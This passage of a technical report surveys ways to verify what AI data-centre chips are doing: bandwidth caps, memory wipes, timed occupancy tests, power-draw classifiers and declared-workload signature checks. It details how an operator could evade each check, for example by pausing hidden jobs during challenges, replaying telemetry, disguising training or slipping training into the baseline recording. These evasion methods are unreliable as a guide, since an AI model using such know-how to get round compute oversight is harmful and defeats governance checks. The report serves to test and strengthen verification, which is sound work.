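The first run would take about 2,000 times as long under the cap. With DiLoCo, transferring the data alone would take 28 hours, about 20 times the length of the original run. Nobody tested DiLoCo with compression here, but *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* cites results in which hundredfold compression did little harm. If compression worked as well on this run, the cap would barely slow training.

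The limit worked better as an alarm. DiLoCo's exchanges produced spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, far above anything inference produced, and the monitoring rule caught them. A more careful cheat would spread the same data out evenly or send it in bursts between the 15-second samples. To catch this, Sarbakysh and Moskvin also set an alarm for 2 gigabytes in an hour, an average of about 560 kilobytes a second. A server generating images continuously at the observed peak rate would also set it off.

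Frontier training would be harder to fit within a bandwidth cap. A model with a trillion parameters has 2 TB of gradients at two bytes each. Compressing them by a factor of 100 leaves 20 GB, which takes 20,000 seconds to send at 1 megabyte a second. If each rack trains alone for 2,000 steps of 10 seconds between exchanges, the computing also takes 20,000 seconds, so the cap would at most double the length of the run. At 100 kilobytes a second, the run would take about ten times as long as without a cap.

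There are good reasons to doubt that an operator could do this today. The essay takes the compression and the rare exchanges from separate research, mostly on much smaller models, and combining them may reduce training efficiency more than either does alone. Each rack would also have to hold the whole model and the running averages that training needs. Still, the essay's estimate differs greatly from others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a 100-fold slowdown as an example of what a reasonable limit could achieve. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, which proposes its own system of caps around groups of inference machines, puts the likely slowdown at 1,000 to 10,000 times, depending on how the cheat trains. None of these numbers comes from a large training run under a real cap, and better algorithms can only lower them.

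Reinforcement learning weakens the separation further, because most of its computation is inference. An operator could generate the model's attempts at tasks on monitored servers and calculate the updates on a small number of hidden chips. The monitored servers would then need new weights from time to time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a 3 GB model would take about eight hours to arrive at 100 kilobytes a second, and considers this delay tolerable. The operator would also have to send the attempts to the hidden chips, but there would be little data to send if it trained only on the most useful 1%.

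### Who enforces the cap

The software that measured the traffic in the experiment ran on the operator's own servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the result "trivially spoofable". This setup might be enough for a company that wants to reassure its own government. Between rival states, the bandwidth limit has to be enforced by hardware that the operator can't reprogram.

Amodo has built a prototype that limits bandwidth at each tray with a data processing unit (DPU), a programmable network card with its own processor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as a success, but they do not report speeds or how the limit affects training or inference. Because the DPU enforces the limit, software on the server's main processor cannot change it. The verifier would still need a reason to trust the DPU, and inspectors would have to confirm that no other cable leaves the tray.

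Limiting traffic is much less work than recording it. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether a device behind a network tap could hash everything on a 400-gigabit link. A 32-core server kept up with large packets but fell behind on the smallest ones, and the encryption hardware in an Nvidia DPU levelled off at about 162 gigabits a second. Installing one such server for each of 10,000 links would be hard to justify. A cap would also make it cheaper to record the traffic that still gets through. A link capped at 1 megabyte (8 megabits) a second carries one fifty-thousandth as much as a 400-gigabit link, and even the slow Python simulation of Cankaya and colleagues' gateway could keep up with that.

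### Caps between machines, wipes over time

A bandwidth cap limits how quickly data can move between machines, and a memory wipe limits how long a machine can keep it. Each covers a gap in the other. If the operator's machines are capped but never wiped, a rack can build up a hidden model over months by exchanging small updates. Wipes without a cap let the operator copy the hidden model to a machine outside the wiped group and bring it back in seconds over a fast link.

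With both memory wipes and a bandwidth cap in place, each wipe restores the rack to the approved model, and a hidden job has to reload its changes through the capped connection. In the trillion-parameter example, a single update may compress well, but months of accumulated updates could easily change every weight. At one byte per parameter, that is 1 TB, which takes more than 11 days to load at 1 megabyte a second, so a weekly wipe would erase it before it finished loading.

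How often to wipe then depends on how long a wipe takes. The table uses the estimates for a GB200 tray with and without disks, and assumes all the trays in a rack are wiped together.

| Working time between wipes | A rack can receive, at 100 KB a second | At 1 MB a second | Time lost if a wipe takes 43 minutes | If it takes 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.36 GB | 3.6 GB | 42% | 96% |
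| 8 hours | 2.9 GB | 29 GB | 8% | 75% |
| 1 day | 8.6 GB | 86 GB | 3% | 50% |
| 1 week | 60 GB | 605 GB | 0.4% | 12.5% |

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping memory every few minutes, which is impossible if each wipe takes 43 minutes. For the essay's own example, a 3 GB model transferred at 100 kilobytes a second, wiping every eight hours is just enough to stop the full model from arriving. Those wipes would take up about 8% of the servers' time. The shorter interval guards against an operator who splits a large model into thousands of pieces of about 5 MB, one per rack. According to the essay, no known work has done this without losing performance.

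The approved model must also be reloaded after each wipe, and under the cap even Llama 2 70B would need 39 hours. The essay would exempt these transfers from the cap, as would Sarbakysh and Moskvin. One way is to load the weights onto a server that the verifier trusts, check that they are on the approved list, and only then send them on at full speed. The exemption needs careful guarding, because a hidden model that got through it could reload as quickly as the approved one after every wipe.

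Memory wiping and bandwidth limits would not stop small changes to an approved model. A 100 MB update would take only 17 minutes to transfer under a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, and the wipe procedure would already have restored the large model that the update modifies.

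## Timed tests of whether a chip is fully occupied

Even a hidden job small enough to get past bandwidth caps and memory wipes needs time on a chip. To look for such a job, the verifier gives the chip a task that needs all of some resource, such as its arithmetic circuits, and times the answer. If the task takes 10 seconds on an idle chip but 12 on this one, something else was probably using the resource.

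A timed test of occupation checks what the chip is doing during the test, regardless of what it has stored. A proof of secure erasure also has a deadline, but it checks what the memory holds, so a machine can fail it by keeping an old file even if its chip is idle.

### A checksum that fills a GPU

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, built what they believed to be the first test of this kind for GPUs. They wanted customers to be able to run code safely on a GPU even if its owner had installed malicious software. Their program computes a checksum, a short number that depends on all the data it covers, over its own code and some random filler. On an Nvidia A100 the test goes like this:

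1. A trusted program on the server's main processor sends a fresh random challenge to each of the GPU's 108 multiprocessors (groups of cores) and starts a clock. It runs inside SGX, a protected area of some Intel processors.
2. The GPU reads the checksum program's code in an order that depends on the challenge, and mixes what it reads into thousands of running totals.
3. It combines the totals into one number and returns it.
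4. The trusted program stops the clock and works out the right number for itself.

The operator can't prepare the answer beforehand because the challenge is unpredictable. It can't easily run another job at the same time either, because the checksum uses every multiprocessor and all 65,536 registers in each. A second job that needed registers would push some of the checksum's values into slower memory, where access takes 30 clock cycles instead of 4. Fetching data from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 cycles, and the checksum fills that time with more arithmetic so that it isn't left free for other work.

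Over 100 runs, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. Ivanov and colleagues set the alarm at 0.4964 seconds. They then simulated an attack by adding a single do-nothing instruction to the program's main loop. Even the minimum time they report for this version, 0.4966 seconds, was just over the limit. The GPU repeated the added instruction 100,000 times, which made the test 0.7% slower. A hidden computation that used the chip for only a millisecond would usually go undetected.

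This version also had no defence against a cheat who runs an altered program while computing the checksum over an untouched copy of the original. To prevent this, the program has to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs, which cut its use of the A100 to 75% of the peak. A further change brought use back to 100%, but then the trusted processor needed between 8 and 39 minutes to check a 12-second run. So no practical version had both the sensitivity and all the defences. Ivanov and colleagues think GPU makers could solve the problem with a small change to the hardware.

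### Four probes aimed at different parts of the chip

A later framework, designed for AI governance, uses four probes that each load a different part of a GPU. Its designers ran most of them alongside ordinary language models to see how much the answers slowed down.

*Parallel hashing* uses proof-of-work puzzles like those in cryptocurrencies. The GPU tries random inputs until one gives a hash below a target value, and each attempt needs a megabyte of memory. This keeps many cores busy, but solving times are random. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so one slow answer is almost no evidence that the chip is doing other work. The average of 300 puzzles still has an uncertainty of about 6%, and reducing that to 1% would take 10,000 puzzles.

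*Sequential delay functions* don't depend on luck. The GPU squares a large number, divides the result by another number, squares the remainder, and so on for perhaps a million steps. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra cores can't speed up a chain of steps. The probe runs hundreds of chains at once to occupy the GPU. The times vary far less than with hashing and grow almost in proportion to the number of steps.

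Both of these run on general-purpose cores, whereas AI models do much of their work on tensor cores, circuits made for multiplying matrices. The *matrix multiplication* probe therefore uses puzzles that require multiplying matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. One product takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, or 0.07 seconds at an H100's peak speed. To check that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes far less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication. A wrong C passes one such check at most half the time, so it passes all five of the probe's checks at most 1 time in 32.

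*Memory-residency hashing* tests whether data have stayed in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory. The designers stored 60 GB of random data there. The verifier sends a random number at an unpredictable moment, and the GPU must compute a hash that reads from scattered locations in the data, each depending on earlier results. If the operator has moved the data into the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch them over a slower connection.

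| Probe | Resource tested | GPU | Competing jobs | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel hashing | general-purpose cores and memory | T4 | models using about 2 and 9 GB | moderate delay with the small model, longer with the large one |
| Sequential delay functions | general-purpose cores | T4 | the same two, and one using about 12 GB | delay that depended on which circuits each model used |
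| Matrix multiplication | tensor cores | H100 | language models of several sizes | longer delay for models that used the tensor cores more |
| Memory-residency hashing | high-bandwidth memory | H100 | language models with up to 72 billion parameters | over 350 milliseconds when the data had left the GPU's memory |

The last result is the clearest. In 550 tests, the designers could easily tell data on the GPU from data in main memory, and they detected the 72-billion-parameter model because it pushed some of the data off the GPU. But 60 GB of data leaves about 20 GB free on an 80 GB H100, and a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs only 14 GB, so the GPU would pass the test while running one. A cheater could also move just 1 GB of the data off the GPU, which would add only about 6 milliseconds if the delay is proportional to the amount moved, as the designers' formula implies.

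The results show that competing work affects the timing, but they do not demonstrate a working detector. The designers set no thresholds and give no rates of false alarms or missed jobs. The competing jobs were also ordinary models that nobody had modified to avoid the probes.

### Checking on-chip memory with a polynomial

All these tests assume that the operator has no faster way to do the task. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) gives this assumption better support by using a calculation for which Gligor and Woo had proved a minimum time and memory. The program treats the words in memory as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at a value of x that the verifier picks. If memory holds 3, 5 and 2, the polynomial is 3 + 5x + 2x². With x = 10, the program starts from 2, multiplies by 10 and adds 5 to get 25, then multiplies by 10 and adds 3 to get 253. The real version,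 called MULTIPASS, also scrambles each word with random values, reads the words in random order and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

The program repeats this 500 times over the same memory. To stay in that memory, malware must displace a word that the calculation needs, so it has to keep swapping itself out to slower memory and back. Doku and Dinda tried this on a hobbyist's circuit board with an ARM processor and 192 KB of fast on-chip memory. Without malware, the test took 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 185 microseconds. Swapping a single word out on each pass added about 4,000 microseconds when using the board's main memory and about 1,000 when using a faster region.

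With 50 runs of each kind, two of the three statistical methods sorted every run correctly, while the other wrongly flagged 9% of the honest runs in one comparison. No errors in 50 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The board is also very different from a data-centre GPU. The test used one core and the software turned off the others, so it did not examine what a hidden job might do with them. The proof applies to an abstract model of a computer, whereas a GPU runs thousands of such calculations in parallel. A single check of the board's full 4 GB took 28 minutes.

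### How large a job could go unnoticed

Suppose a test takes 10.0 seconds on a free chip, with random variation of 0.1 seconds (one standard deviation). If a hidden job takes a share h of the tested resource, the test has to make do with the rest and takes

10 ÷ (1 − h) seconds

The verifier sets the alarm at 10.3 seconds, three standard deviations above normal, so that a chip with no hidden job sets it off about once in 740 tests. A hidden job using 2.9% of the chip raises the average time to 10.3 seconds, so it goes undetected half the time. A job has to use about 4.4% of the chip for the test to catch it 95% of the time.

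Averaging the results of n tests reduces the random variation to 0.1 ÷ √n, so the alarm threshold can be set closer to 10 seconds.

| Tests averaged | Time they take | Alarm limit for the average | Share of the chip caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 10.30 seconds | 4.4% |
| 10 | 100 seconds | 10.09 seconds | 1.4% |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 10.03 seconds | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 10.003 seconds | 0.05% |

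The last rows are optimistic because averaging removes random variation but not an error in the baseline. If the chip is 0.5% slower today because the room is warm, 100 tests will average 10.05 seconds instead of 10, and the verifier will accuse an honest operator. The verifier has to raise the limit to allow for this, and a hidden job using 0.5% of the chip can then go undetected however many tests are run. Using a test whose timing varies less helps more than repeating the test. With the variation that Ivanov and colleagues measured and their alarm limit, a single half-second run would have a 95% chance of catching a job that uses about 0.75% of the chip.

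### Clocks, faster code and helper chips

Temperature can hide the delays that a timed test is meant to detect. Doku and Dinda warn that a hot processor may slow itself down and take tens of milliseconds longer, when the delays they were looking for were 1 to 4 milliseconds. They recommend fixing the clock speed, cooling the device and measuring the baseline again whenever conditions change. That is reasonable when the verifier holds the device, but in a data centre the operator controls the cooling and the clock. The operator could run its chips 5% slow while the verifier measured the baseline, then run them at full speed and have nearly 5% of each chip free during every test. The verifier could instead measure the baseline on its own chips of the same model, but it would have to allow for small differences between chips.

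Faster code has the same effect. Nvidia publishes little about its GPUs' machine instructions, so Ivanov and colleagues had to decode the format. Their hand-built checksum ran around 230% faster than the version produced by Nvidia's tools. If they had used the slower version, an operator with better code could have kept the chip free for more than half of every test. Matrix multiplication also has known shortcuts, such as Strassen's method, which replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven. Checking only the final product wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

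A helper chip can defeat these timed tests, as it can an erasure proof. Ivanov and colleagues propose a time limit shorter than the network delay, but the variation in their measured times is much too large for that. The alarm allows an extra 2.3 milliseconds, enough for light to travel through fibre to a helper 200 kilometres away and back. The four-probe framework can detect a helper of a different model by its rounding errors, but it accepts answers from an identical GPU, and a large data centre has thousands of identical GPUs.

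As with wiping, the remedy is to test all the chips at once. An operator with enough spare chips elsewhere to compute the responses for all of them could run the hidden job on those spare chips instead.

The timer also has to be close by, as in an erasure proof. In SAGE it is inside the server, and in Doku and Dinda's test it is a small separate computer wired to the board. Cankaya mentions a forthcoming design, "Computational accounting", that would instead put the auditor on the network.

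### Surprise tests or constant filling

A timed test checks a chip only while the test is running. An operator that controls the chip's software can pause the hidden job when a challenge arrives, use the whole chip to answer, and then resume the job, losing a few seconds. The language models in the four-probe experiments kept running throughout, so those results are little evidence of whether a timed test would catch a job that pauses when challenged.

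Networks that rent out strangers' computers already use surprise tests. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes how they send random tasks with known answers and deadlines, and penalise machines that fail. The usual fraud on these networks is advertising a chip that is missing or weaker than claimed. A correct answer on time shows that the chip exists and can do the work, but a data centre hiding undeclared workloads would not dispute that.

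Surprise tests of memory are better, because the data must already be in place when the challenge arrives. The designers of the residency probe wait a random time of up to two minutes between challenges, with every length equally likely. Suppose the operator moves the data out for six seconds right after each challenge, runs a large hidden model and puts the data back. The risk is 6 ÷ 120, or 5%, each time. After 60 such bursts, only six minutes of hidden work, the chance of having been caught is

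1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Under the designers' schedule, a new challenge is less likely just after the last one than it is later. A random schedule with the same average wait but a constant chance of a challenge at every moment would nearly double the risk that one arrives during each burst, though the designers saw no practical advantage in other random schedules. These tests use little computing time or power, but they take up memory. A hidden job that fits in the remaining memory can run undisturbed.

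The alternative is to run challenges constantly, as already suggested for spare capacity, so that a paused job never has a chance to resume. This suits idle chips best, because the verifier chooses the task and can pick one whose maximum speed is well known. On the example fleet, filling the 72,000 chip-hours that the accounts left unexplained would use about 50 megawatt-hours if each chip draws 700 watts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $5,000 before cooling, which is trivial compared with the price of 1,000 accelerators.

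Constant filling is much less attractive on chips with paying customers. In ten-minute trials with language models running, the hashing and delay-function probes noticeably reduced tokens per second. The declared job also delays the probes' answers by an amount that changes with demand, so the verifier can't easily tell whether a late answer comes from higher demand or a hidden job.

Ivanov and colleagues propose a way around this. When their checksum finishes, it would release only the parts of the GPU that the declared job needs and keep the rest, so that no other program could start. In their test, a matrix multiplication ran at normal speed after the check, but they simulated an attack on the checksum, not on this arrangement.

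A proof of useful work would waste less computation, since the useful job's own calculations would serve as the puzzle. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists such proofs among the ways that might confirm that declared work ran. They would give the verifier a trustworthy count of the useful operations a chip performed, but not the chip's best achievable speed, which the verifier also needs to account for the chip's use.

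## Power and telemetry experiments that look for training

A verifier can measure the electricity a chip draws without taking up part of the chip, as timed tests do. Every operation switches transistors, and switching uses energy, so the current rises and falls as a program moves between heavy arithmetic and waiting for data. Researchers have used these patterns mainly to recognise training, because many proposed rules would restrict it.

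### Why training leaves a pattern

A training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update. The backward pass works out how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The weight update needs little arithmetic but a lot of reading from and writing to memory, so memory speed limits it and the chip briefly draws less current.

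Inference runs only the forward pass. The chip draws less power when generating text, which is limited by memory speed, than when reading a prompt, which is limited by arithmetic speed.

Large training runs add a slower cycle, in which all the chips compute and then wait while they exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which the cycle repeats about once a second and power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. Because the chips pause together, the cycle should be visible on the electricity supply of a whole building. On a single A100, which has no other chip to wait for, the cycle changed the power by only about 0.4%. A verifier that monitors one chip therefore has to rely on the phases within a step.

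### A probe on the cable or the chip's own counters

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. Their coil responds to changes faster than 34 cycles a second but not to steady current, so it shows patterns in the GPU's activity but not its total energy use. It also doesn't measure the current the GPU draws through its slot on the circuit board.

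Software can read the chip's own sensors through Nvidia's management library, NVML. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine NVML counters, including power, temperature, clock speeds and the amount of memory in use. Reading each counter once a second did not measurably slow the chip.

These readings are much coarser than the probe's. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and found that on the A100 and H100 the power reading covers only 25% of the running time. One short program on an A100 appeared to draw anything from 80 to 200 watts, depending on when the sensor was sampling. Among the other counters, clock speed is a single instantaneous value, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), whereas tensor core activity is averaged over the whole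 interval.

A more serious problem is that the counter readings reach the verifier through software that the operator controls. The operator could replay readings from an approved job while the chip trains a secret model. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware prevents this by protecting the counters, signing the readings and checking the monitoring software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* points out that such hardware does not yet exist. The Manifund funding page for a follow-up project, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, acknowledges that an evader could forge the readings and proposes physical sensors instead.

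A verifier can trust its own probe more than telemetry that passes through the operator's software. The verifier still needs access to the building and a way to ensure that nobody moves the probe to another cable. The operator can also disguise the workload by changing it, but this usually slows training somewhat.

A cheap external meter can help check a GPU's power counters. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a household smart plug and ran 49 workloads. On ordinary workloads, each extra watt the GPU reported added about 0.97 watts at the wall. Some disguised training kept the CPU unusually busy, and the plug recorded the extra power this used, which the GPU's counters missed.

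### Five seconds of current

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took nearly 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying memory and sitting idle. They made ten recordings of each model doing each task and of each non-AI workload, for a total of 930.

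They reduced each recording to 30 numbers. Twenty-two describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and the other eight describe its timing, such as how often the current drops and how regularly it repeats. None depends on the absolute strength of the current, so a job doesn't count as training merely because it draws more power.

The classifier consists of two random forests. The first separates AI from non-AI work, and the second separates training from inference. Each forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, and each tree puts the numbers through a series of yes-or-no comparisons.

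Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier by repeatedly training it on some of the models and trying it on the rest. It was right 97% of the time. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%, since that was the largest class. But some of the test models were closely related to ones the classifier had been trained on. For instance, three of the 17 models were different sizes of Qwen3, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the classifier works on entirely new model families.

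The high sampling rate mattered little. Over 98% of the signal's power lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% with only 38,000 readings a second. A larger limitation is that the inference recordings covered only prompt processing, while a real inference service also spends much of its time generating text.

### One reading a second on nine kinds of GPU

Rahman and Tajdari covered more variety in less detail. They made 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The workloads included text generation, image recognition, cryptocurrency mining and scientific computing. Their classifier, also based on random forests, used 166 features of each 30-second window. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others.

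The classifier also worked well on kinds of GPU that were missing from its training data. Whichever kind was left out, the classifier's accuracy on that GPU was above 99% for undisguised work. This required training on a range of GPUs. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

The patterns over time were essential. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simpler test based on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Of 286 configurations that were not training, 101 fell in the range typical of training. Many of these were running image recognition or reading prompts, tasks that keep the arithmetic circuits as busy as training does.

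They argue that measuring energy gives the verifier a lasting advantage. The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens uses about three times as much energy as running inference on them. An operator can't avoid the extra computation without giving up the weight updates. The comparison only works if the verifier knows how many tokens the chip processed, because a chip training on a third as many tokens would use about the same energy as one running inference.

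### How well disguised training escaped

Both studies also tested training disguised as other work. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises. Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings.

| What the classifier had learned from | Gargiulo and Kulp: share caught | Rahman and Tajdari: share caught |
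|---|---|---|
| No disguised training | 30–100% | 0–100% |
| Other disguises, but not the one tested | at least 99% for three, 48–88% for the fourth | 92% on average, 43% for the worst family |
| The disguise tested | 100% for three, 86–100% for the fourth, on new models | 100% |

The middle row matters most, because a capable operator would practise in private and use a disguise that the verifier had never seen. The low figures in both studies come from the same general type of disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp countered it with a second test that looks for the short drop in current during a weight update, which raised detection to at least 98%.

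That figure calls for some caution. The researchers designed the second test after seeing which disguise beat the first, so the figure doesn't show how the system would handle another disguise they hadn't anticipated. They also set the test's threshold just high enough to cause no false alarms on their own recordings of inference and non-AI workloads, so it might cause some at a new site.

But disguising training reduced its speed by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. Spreading the work over several GPUs didn't help hide it in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, where the classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised multi-GPU training. Their largest machine had only eight GPUs, and they did not test an operator who rewrites the low-level code that runs on the chip.

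### How false alarms add up

A data centre has to apply these tests all day, every day. There are 17,280 five-second windows in a day, so a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1% will wrongly flag an honest chip about

17,280 × 0.01 ≈ 173 times a day

The 1,000 accelerators in the example data centre would produce about 173,000 false flags. Rahman and Tajdari measured false flags in 3.06% of 30-second windows. At that rate, each chip would still cause 88 false flags a day.

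Suppose one of the 1,000 chips secretly trains all day, and the classifier flags 99% of its windows. That gives 17,107 correct flags and about 172,600 false ones from the other chips, so only 9% of the flags would be correct. The share is this low because training is rare in a data centre that does almost nothing but inference. In the laboratory, where the classifier might have scored about 99%, a large share of the recordings were training.

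Inspectors can't investigate every flag, but they can count them. If errors occur independently, a chip that runs no undeclared training will have about 173 flags a day, give or take 13. It would almost never exceed a limit of 240, while a chip that ran 15 minutes of undeclared training would have about 350 flags. Counting also helps detect disguised training. A classifier that recognises only 43% of disguised windows would miss ten independent windows in a row less than 1% of the time.

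Errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because they depend on what the chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings, also from an H200. The one trained to resist disguises flagged every window of prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows, but it missed every window of one hidden training run. The new recordings used a much smaller model and a different sampling rate, which may explain part of the failure. If a busy service caused the same error in a data centre, its chips would exceed any sensible limit on flagged windows every day, and counting flags over a longer period wouldn't help.

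### Combining evidence from a whole building

Kimpson and colleagues reduce the number of tests by measuring the whole facility's power draw. Their method looks for the once-a-second training cycle and tracks it as its speed drifts. They have tried it only in simulation, where it detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

They combine the windows by keeping a running score, which starts at 1. They compare each new window with 5,000 simulated windows in which the building's main job was inference. If p is roughly the share of those windows that look at least as much like training, they multiply the score by

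1 ÷ (2√p)

An ordinary window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the score by 0.71, while a window that only 1% of the comparison windows match multiplies it by 5. The formula is chosen so that the factor averages 1 when no large training run is present. If the windows are independent, the score of a building without such a run has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever passing 1,000, however long the verifier keeps watching. Two consecutive windows that look more like training than all 5,000 comparison windows would push the score past 1,000.

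The score raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. It detected 87% of day-long training runs that used the most effective disguise found. In small experiments, that disguise increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93%.

The meter can be fairly simple. It needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%, because each one covered about a whole cycle and smoothed it out. Equipment that steadies a data centre's power demand for the grid could also hide the cycle, so the meter may have to go between that equipment and the chips.

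The simulation is less informative about small hidden jobs. Its normal background already included four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, each using a little over 1% of the building's peak AI power, so the method is set up to ignore jobs of that size. The smallest main training run tested had a 20% share. The 72,000 unexplained chip-hours in the example data centre come to 10%, between those two sizes. Nobody has yet checked the simulated inference against measurements from a real facility.

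### What an alarm means

An alarm from any of these systems means that the signal resembled training. Some other jobs with a regular cycle, including large batches of inference, can also set off the facility meter. On a site that has declared some training, the verifier must also determine whether the declared run or a hidden one caused the alarm.

The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the declaration was complete. Suppose the operator of the example data centre uses its spare hours to run a second, undeclared model that plans cyberattacks. A perfect classifier would correctly label this as inference and raise no alarm. The same applies to undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson ran such work for almost an hour, and a classifier trained to find training raised no alarm.

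The classifier's output is harder to predict for work that was missing from the examples. A random forest assigns every recording to one of its existing classes, even if the recording resembles none of the examples. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their examples lacked data processing and services with many simultaneous users, both of which are common in data centres. Some new workloads would cause false alarms and others would pass unnoticed, and the verifier couldn't tell in advance which. To catch every kind of undeclared work, the verifier would need a model fitted only to the declared work, with an alarm for anything that departs from it.

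## Power experiments that compare a chip with its declaration

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart proposed a way to flag any undeclared work. An inspector first reads the operator's code, confirms that the chips are doing an approved job, and records their power draw at the same time. Later, the inspector no longer sees the code and only checks that the power draw stays close to the recording. Kimpson calls this a signature check and found no earlier test of it with a sensor outside the chip.

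Checking whether a chip is running its declared work, rather than whether it is training, comes much closer to completeness because the verifier doesn't have to list the forbidden jobs or guess how an operator might disguise them. It also makes deception harder. Scher and Thiergart think a state could tolerate making training 20% slower so that it looked like inference. Resembling any kind of inference would be enough to fool a training detector, but to pass a signature check, the chip's current has to look like that of one particular declared job.

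The operator has to declare everything its chips do, including standing idle, and the verifier needs a good recording of the power signature of each declared activity. Baker and colleagues suggest making the recordings on similar chips that the verifier trusts, or having the operator predict the signature from a model of the workload. Recording on the operator's own chips avoids using one machine's signature to check another, but gives the operator a chance to tamper with the recording.

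### A day of current from one chip

Kimpson tested one Nvidia H200 at Amodo Design, using a clamp-on current probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's. He recorded 23.4 hours of data at about 200,000 readings a second. All the AI work used one language model with 168 million parameters. The declared activities were generating text, reading prompts and idling.

The hidden job was training. In some runs, it took turns with declared inference (time-sharing). In others, both programs stayed loaded and the chip's driver switched rapidly between them (co-location), so training used inference's spare capacity. Kimpson also tried disturbing the timing of the training steps and lowering the chip's power limit.

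As in the earlier work, a short list of numbers (here 25) describes the shape of the signal in each five-second window and ignores its strength. The detector, an isolation forest, learned only from declared work. To build each of its 500 trees, the program picks one of the 25 numbers and a cut-off at random, splits the declared windows at that cut-off, and keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. A new window that resembles the declared work passes many cuts before its branch ends, because it falls among many similar windows, while an unusual window passes few. The fewer cuts a window passes, on average across the trees, the higher its anomaly score.

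Kimpson set the alarm threshold using recordings of text generation and idling from another day, so that 5% of the windows in those recordings scored above it. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold and ends after five consecutive windows that don't.

This detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group of disguised training, although it had been given no examples of training workloads. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a test day that contained 188 complete episodes of time-shared training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Over 8.8 hours of declared work it raised one false alarm, while the chip was idle. It was also in alarm for 99.8% of the undeclared non-AI work that the training classifier had not flagged.

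Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training started, so the monitor didn't have to raise a new one. The test day included no co-located training, so the results for that disguise come only from the recordings Kimpson used during development.

The margin was also thin. The threshold was 0.629. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while co-located training, ordinary training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. In the hardest case, a co-located run in which neither program ever paused, the lowest window score was 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, it moved as high as 0.641.

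### How a bad recording blinds the monitor

Some of the declared recordings train the forest on normal work, and others set the threshold. Kimpson changed each group in turn.

If inspectors record text generation but forget to record idling, the forest gives idle windows high scores. On the test day, this put the monitor in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. The monitor is useless in that state, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and make a new recording.

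If the inspectors leave idling out of the examples used to fit the forest but include it in the recordings that set the threshold, the forest still gives idling high anomaly scores. The threshold must now accept nearly all of that idling, so it rises from 0.629 to 0.786, above the score of any hidden training episode. The monitor therefore missed all 188 episodes, but it looked excellent from the outside because it raised no alarm on declared work.

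An operator could get a similar result on purpose by running training during the recording. The threshold is the score that 5% of the windows exceed, and Kimpson's came from 340 windows. Adding 18 windows of training makes 358, and 5% of 358 is 17.9, so the training windows fill almost exactly the share allowed above the threshold, and the threshold rises into the range of the training scores. Those 18 windows last 90 seconds in a recording of about half an hour, and they reduced detection of the hardest co-located run from 100% to zero.

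| What the recordings contained | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| All declared work | caught all 188 episodes | one alarm in 8.8 hours |
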